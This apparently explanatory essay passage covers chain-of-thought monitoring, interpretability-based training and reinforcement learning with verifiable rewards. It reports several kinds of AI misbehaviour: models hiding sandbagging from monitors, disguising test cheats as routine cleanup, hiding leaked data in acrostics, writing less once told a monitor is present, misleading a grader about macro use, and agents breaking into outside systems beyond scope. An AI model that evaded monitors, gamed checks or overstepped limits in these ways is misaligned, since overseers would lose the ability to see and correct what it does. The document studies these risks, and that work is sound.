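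This nearly reverses Ought's advice. Ought wanted people to judge the reasoning steps and train on those judgements, whereas OpenAI wants overseers to read the steps but keep their judgements out of training. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to stop writing it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. Ought had in mind many small components with too little computation and memory to hide much. A reasoning model's text comes from one very large network, which may be able to reason without writing all of its reasoning down. But OpenAI's approach still carries the risk Ought wanted to avoid, because training on outcomes rewards a model for gaming the measure. Reading the unscored text is one of the main ways to notice when a model does this.

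### Why hard problems need writing

We can expect the text to contain useful information because of how transformers are built. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. This limits how many steps the model can take in sequence before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to feed an intermediate result, such as the 408 in the egg example, back into the bottom layer. An ordinary transformer can do that only by writing the result down and reading it. Most people face a similar limit when they multiply two four-digit numbers without paper.

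If sabotage takes long planning, then, the model has to write some of that planning down, and an overseer can read it unless the model has learnt to disguise it. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "unique opportunity for AI safety". The paper was an unusual collaboration between competitors, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They recommended more research on monitoring written reasoning, but warned that the opportunity was fragile and that such monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour.

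The argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that takes little thought, and how much misbehaviour that includes depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In a later exchange under Christiano's post, one commenter said that transformers could not reliably combine even two remembered facts without writing, and that making them larger hardly helped. Another said that models forced to answer at once still get most questions right, and that they need visible reasoning only for problems at the edge of their ability. If the second commenter was right, the range of tasks that a model can do without visible reasoning would grow with each generation.

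### What weakens it

By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing", for several reasons. Models now reason between messages to people, exchanges with other AI systems and tool calls. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

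OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) followed in November and looked for causes. It measured how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can shape their chain of thought on request, which OpenAI calls controllability. Base models that predict text better could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the trials, models with more control over their text were no more successful at evading a monitor, so the proxies could exaggerate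 the problem.

The architectural cause has attracted the most public alarm. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, that OpenAI used in part of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It works like this:

1. The network sends a token's internal numbers, its vector, through a block of layers.
2. It feeds the output of the block straight back in and applies the same layers again, as many times as the design allows.
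3. Only after the last pass does the vector continue to the rest of the network, which eventually produces a token.

A looped model takes a further step of reasoning on each pass without writing any words in between, so it can reason for longer than an ordinary transformer before it has to write. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which makes them commercially attractive. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on the text.

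Pachocki answered that OpenAI had restricted the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He accepted that monitoring might get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's evidence supports him only in part. The company is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its text. But its November study found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, and looping is plausibly one of them because it adds sequential steps before the next token.

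Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until the models' reasoning was completely opaque. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might".

### The measurements on GPT-6 Astra

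OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests behind this statement are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

In the standard tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. Some tasks include a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took or predict something about the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. Researchers show the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything, and compare its answers with the truth.

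The score, called g-mean², combines how often the monitor catches what it should with how often it clears what it should. In the usual definition it is the product of the two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

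Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts, but it remained in a few kinds of task. On some health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical case. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction.

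Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but it was also partly because Astra hid its behavior less skillfully. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures by hiding them in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and captions. When monitors could see everything, however, they did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

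OpenAI then tested whether the models could evade monitoring if they tried. An early sign of this ability is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought. OpenAI measures it with more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with such an instruction, such as avoiding certain words. In March 2026, the company published a reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra could write its reasoning in alternating capital and small letters while keeping it coherent. When told to think about anything except the question, it described a quiet room with a desk and a mug, and then gave the right answer.

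| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed the instruction (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate failures caught from the chain of thought, with the model told to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

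GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, obeyed only 1.7% of the time on the first of these tests. The minutes in the third row measure difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for the problem, not how long the model takes.

The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is the clearest sign that models need to write out less of their reasoning, but the size of the jump is uncertain. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate rough estimate of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes is more than twice Sol's figure.

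The last row of the table comes from a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Researchers told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the models were also told to hide the sandbagging, a monitor reading Sol's reasoning still caught nearly every case, but a monitor reading Astra's missed about nine in ten. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost no sandbagging by either model, whether or not they were told to hide it. OpenAI accepts that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

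In most of these tests, researchers ordered Astra to misbehave or to evade the monitor, so the results show what it can do but give little evidence of what it tends to do. A more troubling result came from a test in which researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. A monitor reading its reasoning caught every successful attack. The researchers then added a message saying that such a monitor was present, but did not ask Astra to evade it. Astra wrote much less, and some of its attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught them all.

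Researchers asked Astra to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while it worked on a software task. They chose problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, too many for it to manage without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved some, but a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics detected it every time. This directly supports the idea that models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and it suggests that Astra cannot yet hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The danger is mostly from misbehaviour that needs little reasoning, and the range of such misbehaviour is growing.

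OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it is better aligned than Sol and more likely to respect security restrictions. That may well be true, but fading reasoning makes it harder to check. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. It could make that judgement because Astra had mentioned the evaluation in writing. If a later model detected a test without mentioning it, its good behaviour would seem like stronger evidence than it was.

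The trend continued with the next release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the situations where it matters most. OpenAI's results do not yet show this, since monitors that see actions as well as reasoning still catch particular attempts at sabotage and escape.

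### Which premises held

Christiano was right that written reasoning would become a main source of ability. He also bet that the gap between models with and without aids such as chains of thought and tools would widen. That looked right for some time, and a later commenter on his post cited supporting results for both. On the hardest problems, models still do better when they write out their reasoning, as the secret mathematics test shows. But models can now do without writing what used to take a page of working, so less and less of what they do depends on the text.

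His guess that end-to-end optimisation would matter only marginally was wrong. He had expected agents to imitate steps people approve of, without a score to maximise. Reasoning models instead learn to reason through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which undid some of what he had been counting on. In 2026, OpenAI routinely sees cases of models cheating to pass its tests, even though they do not yet match people at everything. Pachocki gives the serious example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were clearly out of scope.

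The claim about weaker models was right about the technology, but developers did not act on it. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, and is easier to monitor. This is very close to what Christiano had in mind. But developers had no reason to stop at small models, and they also made the underlying networks stronger. OpenAI identified better base models as one cause of silent reasoning.

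People could inspect each step, and doing so was useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Christiano's critic was right that outcome training would make the reasoning less readable, but underestimated how readable it would remain for the first few years. The UK AI Security Institute says even Astra's reasoning is generally intelligible, although it is more compressed than Sol's and has more unclear phrases.

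### Compared with reasoning nobody can read

Without agents that reason in readable text, developers would probably have built models of similar ability that do more of their thinking in vectors. Written reasoning still compares well with that alternative. An overseer who can't read a model's reasoning can still see its actions, which are enough to recognise many kinds of destruction. When OpenAI tested sabotage of its own systems, a sensitive monitor with access to the whole record missed almost nothing. But actions reveal much less about intent. A model that fails a safety test on purpose can look just like one that cannot do the task, and a sentence of reasoning may be the only visible difference. Pachocki hopes that monitors that read a network's internal activations can make up for some of what is lost without readable reasoning, and he describes them as a direction OpenAI is pursuing.

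The comparison with slower progress is much less favourable. Training models to reason made them far more capable, but the property that made this reassuring has weakened as they improved. The weakening has not stopped a release. OpenAI said alongside Astra that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for that limit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about two months.

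A developer could still choose the more readable option by running a smaller model for longer. Each request would then take more computing power and time, while a competitor that looped its layers would need less of both than before. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with technical specifications, so that companies that keep their models' reasoning readable would not bear this disadvantage alone.

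## Interpretability used to train and repair models

OpenAI tries to keep training pressure off its models' chains of thought, but some researchers want to use a model's internal activations to guide its training. They hope to repair faults that are hard to see from outside, and some also expect models to learn from fewer examples. Critics fear that such training would make the activations useless for checking the model, just when written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

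### Steering a model while it trains

The most ambitious plan is intentional design, proposed by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and sells services based on them. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compares ordinary training to open-loop control, like a toaster on a timer that heats for the same time even if the toast is burning. Developers usually train a model, test it, change the data or the reward, and train again. McGrath wants training to be closed-loop, like a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. Interpretability would provide the measurement by showing what each example is about to teach the model, and a supervisor would decide which lessons to keep. The supervisor would usually be another AI model, since no person could review every example.

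His example is a text in which the speaker does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, which an automated system labels in plain words. Each training step also produces a gradient, which shows how changes inside the model would affect its error. Goodfire then scores each feature by how much the text would affect it:

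sᵢ = average over all tokens t of aᵢ(t) × (fᵢ · g(t))

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and g(t) is the gradient at that token. A feature gets a large score if it is active and the gradient points along its direction. On the pirate text, the affected features included some for words of encouragement and for phrases beginning with "So", which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

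An engineer could then try to teach the model the arithmetic without the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because the data still favour pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire's rule is therefore "not fighting backprop". Backprop is short for backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gives inoculation prompting as an example of a method that follows the rule. Researchers tell a model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tests. If it exploits them, it is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to cheat against instructions. But the method is still open-loop, because every example gets the same prompt regardless of what it would have taught the model.

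Closed-loop training could make models safer, because models often learn things from their data that nobody intended. In one series of experiments, models trained on bad code or bad medical advice became broadly malicious. Developers now try to anticipate such effects and weaken them by adding more varied data. McGrath would rather observe what a model is learning during training and block what is unwanted.

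McGrath also expects this approach to make models more capable. A person's comment on an answer contains far more information than a single score, and ordinary training discards most of it. If interpretability tools could turn a comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" into changes to the right parts of the network, the model would need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Developers could use this to teach programming or chemistry as well as behaviour. McGrath forecasts that models will learn dramatically more from the same computing power. However, he says that Goodfire's current techniques shape relatively simple behaviours and that researchers still have to find out how the meaning of a model's parts changes during training.

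### Rewarding a model by its activations

Goodfire's first published demonstration is much narrower. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can check such claims by searching the web, but Prasad and colleagues estimate that using it to reward the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. Instead, they had Gemini check a limited set of claims and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Calculating the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

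The method works like this:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question, for example about history, law or biology.
2. One probe finds each factual claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high, Gemma has to decide, in a separate conversation, whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and write a suitable response.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. From this copy's activations, a third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
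5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward for a response is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

and the original Gemma also judges the legibility and relevance. Because the reward is a product, a garbled response earns little even if its probe score is high. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also steered training towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

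*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the experiment, suggests some reasons why a model might make an error that its own activations can reveal. Models need to be able to make things up to write fiction, and a model may not be sure that the task calls for facts. Earlier training may also have rewarded confident answers that nobody checked. The activations do seem to contain information about the error. When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 responses to each false claim and had the untrained Gemma pick the best by rating them in words, it did nearly 15 percentage points worse than the probes.

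### What the 58% consists of

On 999 questions held out from training, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Three effects contributed to this.

| Effect | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims, on balance | 13% |

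Only the first effect is a change in the model itself. The others require the probes to keep running while people use the model, and the headline figure also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and choosing the best. Inserting corrections produces much of the reduction in false claims even without training. According to Goodfire, the untrained Gemma made about 25% fewer false claims once its own corrections appeared in the text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for monitoring a model in use than for changing it through training.

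The system also misses many false claims. The probes flagged about 56 of every 100 that the trained model made. Of the flagged claims, Gemma corrected about 12 and mishandled 24. It retracted the other 20, which warns the reader but doesn't supply the right answer.

A model can hallucinate less by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues counted the claims in its answers. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, perhaps because the corrections made the model more cautious. On ten standard tests of ability, most scores changed by less than a point. The largest change was on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the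 text to break down.

Gemini supplied the verdicts used to train the probes and also graded the final results, so its mistakes could affect both the probes and the grades. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the grades by hand, but a test with a different grader would be stronger evidence. Even so, the result, a gain in honesty with little change in general ability, is close to the safety improvement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

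### Tracing a fault to the training data

Interpretability can also help repair a model without being used in the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The fault appeared during training.

A Natural Language Autoencoder turns activations into ordinary text, using three copies of the model:

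1. The first copy is frozen, and researchers take an activation from it.
2. The second receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.

Training adjusts the second and third copies to bring the recreated activation closer to the original. If the third copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. The score is

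share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

so always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report scores between 0.6 and 0.8. They also checked whether the two copies were communicating in a private code. They found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

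In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the English prompt contained any plausible clue. The word "vodka" came later, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose real first language was not English.

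This suggested that somebody might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also investigated a fault in which the model kept answering 48 although its own working gave 24. They already suspected that mathematics problems with wrong answers in the training data caused it.

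These cases are good evidence that the tool can help find a cause, but they don't measure how well the repair worked. The tool's descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. The tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it too slow to be practical for everything a model produces during reinforcement learning.

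### Does a test survive being a target?

In the language case, engineers could correct the data without rewarding the model for what the descriptions contained. The dispute is mainly about methods that reward a model for what an interpretability tool finds inside it. Some safety researchers call this "the most forbidden technique".

The objection is that people need to keep some method of checking models out of training. A teacher who drills a class on the exact exam questions can no longer use the exam to find out what the class has learnt. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final test that models haven't been trained to pass. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Natural Language Autoencoders, warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would make the method less useful for audits.

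In a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind researcher, one critic argued that developers who train on a model's activations as well as its behaviour may have nothing left to check. If they train only on behaviour, they can still check the model's chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, they can still check the activations.

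The post's author replies that the result depends on the training method. If a developer adds a probe's reading directly to the error that training minimises, the training algorithm calculates which changes to the weights would lower the reading, and the easiest of these may not change the behaviour. If the reading serves only as a reward, the algorithm receives a score for each response but does not calculate how to change the weights to lower it. Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could change the readings only by writing different text. As Goodfire's leaders acknowledge in The Cognitive Revolution interview, other experiments have found that models can learn to evade probes under some training methods.

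Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so it helps to give the model a good alternative. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which the DeepMind researcher worked on, removes an unwanted concept from a model's activations during training to encourage the model to learn the task another way. The researcher says this "seems to somewhat work". Regularly retraining the probe as the model changes could be worse in the long run, because the model might learn to represent information in ways that no probe can easily read. One commenter had a different intuition, and expected reward-based training to do more damage than training directly through a probe, since a model that learnt to avoid one probe by trial and error might avoid others too.

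Goodfire's experiment is somewhat encouraging because the probe that flags false claims still worked after training. Depending on whether corrections appeared in the text, between 85% and 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught between 56% and 61% of all false claims. But the reward never depended on this probe, so the model had no direct incentive to evade it.

The two probes that supplied the reward are a better test. After training, using them to select good responses worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, although Prasad and colleagues made this comparison on only one training run. McGrath says that when Goodfire trained the model for too long, its text became incoherent before the reward signal failed. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

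Hallucinations are also an unusually easy case, because an independent check exists. If the model had learnt to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate, Gemini's web searches would have shown it. Nobody can look up whether a model is deceiving its developers, so if a probe for deception failed in the same way, the training would appear to have worked. This is probably the most important limit on what the experiment shows about catastrophic risk.

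### Keeping some tools for auditing

McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and auditing with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, but an audit happens once before release and can use slower, more thorough methods. Natural Language Autoencoders would suit auditing, since they take too much compute to run throughout training.

The plan works only if damage to one tool leaves the others intact. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a model that broke this assumption could make several of them fail at once. McGrath says experiments have not yet shown whether this would happen, or whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one. Researchers could start to answer both questions by testing models with deliberately planted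 faults.

Anthropic has already used such a model to test Natural Language Autoencoders. Its researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive, and AI auditors tried to discover it without seeing the training data that had implanted it. The auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with Natural Language Autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. McGrath wants tests like this to show that auditors do at least as well on models trained with intentional design as on other models.

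The low success rate supports another of the defenders' arguments, that interpretability is not yet a reliable test and critics are protecting something that may never work. But the tools already produce useful evidence. When Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, it also set a variable to indicate that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader, though its written output contained no such reasoning. If training had rewarded the model for harmless-looking descriptions, this evidence might have disappeared while the cheating continued.

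The two sides largely agree about current frontier models. McGrath says nobody should use these methods in a frontier training run with the current level of understanding. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, advises against using them to make a model less deceptive, and accepts that doing so might never be safe. The DeepMind researcher wants more experiments before deciding whether using them on frontier models would do more good than harm.

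They disagree more about what developers will do in the meantime. The researcher thinks large companies are unlikely to add such methods to their training systems soon because it would be too much trouble. A commenter found that unconvincing and claimed to be able to make the changes in a few days at most. The critic who described the fallbacks expected companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody had already shown that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. That fear seems reasonable, given how often AI companies have to choose between a useful method and a slower, safer one.

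### Honest models and faster learners

The evidence so far comes from repairs that reduce false claims or answers in the wrong language. These repairs make a model more honest or reliable but add little to its ability to design a weapon or break into a computer. They could still lead a company to release the model sooner.

Besides repairing models, the method behind Features as Rewards could extend reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, to tasks where no such program exists. A probe that takes little compute could supply the rewards. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the method next to reduce flattery and to shorten code and reasoning without loss of performance. Reducing flattery would be another gain in honesty, but shorter reasoning would mainly save money, and it would leave overseers with less text to read.

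The promised ability to learn from fewer examples raises a bigger problem, because it would apply to almost any skill, including dangerous ones. But unlike H3, intentional design would at least tie the capability gain to understanding, because choosing what a model learns requires tools that can distinguish one lesson from another. McGrath argues that this gives interpretability researchers a measurable goal, since better tools should produce better training. Companies might then invest more in understanding their models, but they would mostly fund tools that improve training, and a tool that separates arithmetic from pirate speech well may still be bad at detecting a hidden motive.

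Goodfire has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. It recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its contracts start at seven figures. One commenter on the DeepMind researcher's post could not see how investors expected to recover that much money unless the company helped train frontier models. The researcher doubted this was the plan, because there are only about five potential customers and they could develop the methods themselves. Balsam says Goodfire also has an incentive to keep models monitorable, because it sells safeguards that monitor models in use and would damage that product if its training methods made monitoring impossible.

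The company has also kept some of its methods private. McGrath gives commercial reasons and a safety reason similar to the one Soares gave in the dispute over publishing interpretability research. The safety concern is that if a line of work turns out to be dangerous, a company that has already published every step except the last cannot take that work back. But outside researchers cannot check whether a private method makes models harder to audit.

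## Training on answers that can be checked automatically

Goodfire trained probes to supply a reward because checking every factual claim on the web cost too much. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check answers at almost no cost. Developers now use such programs to train their reasoning models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method is mainly relevant to two of the five questions: how much sooner dangerous abilities arrive, and whether a check still works once a model is trained to pass it. It does little to replace opaque systems, because a verifier works equally well on any network and nobody has to understand the network to use one.

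### Eight answers to one question

Take the question about 17 trays of 24 eggs, 9 of which break. Training on it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A verifier compares each final number with the answer key. It gives 1 for 399 and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program works out how well each answer did compared with the rest of the group.
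4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too abruptly.
5. The adjusted model moves on to new questions.

In a common version of the method, called group-relative policy optimization, the comparison in step 3 is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

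If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
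| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few of the model's eight answers to the question are correct. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that is already right some of the time.

The verifier also doesn't check the steps that led to the answer. If the model writes 17 × 24 = 418 and then 418 − 9 = 399, its two mistakes cancel out, and the answer earns the same 1.73 as one reached by correct steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites several earlier papers for the point that rewarding only outcomes can hide invalid steps.

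### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024 but kept most of the training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method and released the resulting models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which the researchers trained from a base model without showing it any worked solutions. They suspected that human examples would keep it from finding better ways to reason.

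At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. One reward was for correctness, which simple rules checked by comparing mathematical answers with a key and running code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

Training raised R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of its 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had trained it on examples of either.

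R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can follow.

R1's training had two stages of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek tested the model before and after each. The first stage concentrated on reasoning problems. The last 400 steps of the second stage added rewards from a model trained to predict which answers people would find more helpful. The first two tests below have answers that a program can check. In the other two, an AI judge compares answers to general requests. All figures are percentages.

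| Test | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning problems greatly improved the model's mathematics but barely improved its answers to general requests, which got much better only after DeepSeek added a reward for helpfulness. DeepSeek built that reward using the same format for comparing answers as the ArenaHard benchmark, so part of the later gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that kind of judge. The company kept this phase short because longer training against the learned reward led the model to exploit it.

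### Old abilities or new ones?

Researchers disagree about what the training adds. On one view, often called sharpening, the base model could already solve the problems once in a while, and training only makes it do so reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

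A problem that the model solves on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one such problem to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average first-attempt accuracy on the two problems rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from about 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest school problems it solved. The base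 model had at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that current training of this kind keeps a model within the limits of its base model, whereas copying a stronger model's reasoning can take it beyond them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the measure is at fault. It reports that trained models outperform base models at every k when an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The manual check by Yue and colleagues partly addresses this objection, but it covered few problems.

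A better objection comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that a problem which the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Any further training on it can't raise that score, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can lose other problems. A fall in the total could therefore hide real gains. When they followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row, a fair number became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others dropped out. They then trained a model mainly on problems it rarely or never solved. These are the percentages of problems solved:

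| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard group-relative training | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Training weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

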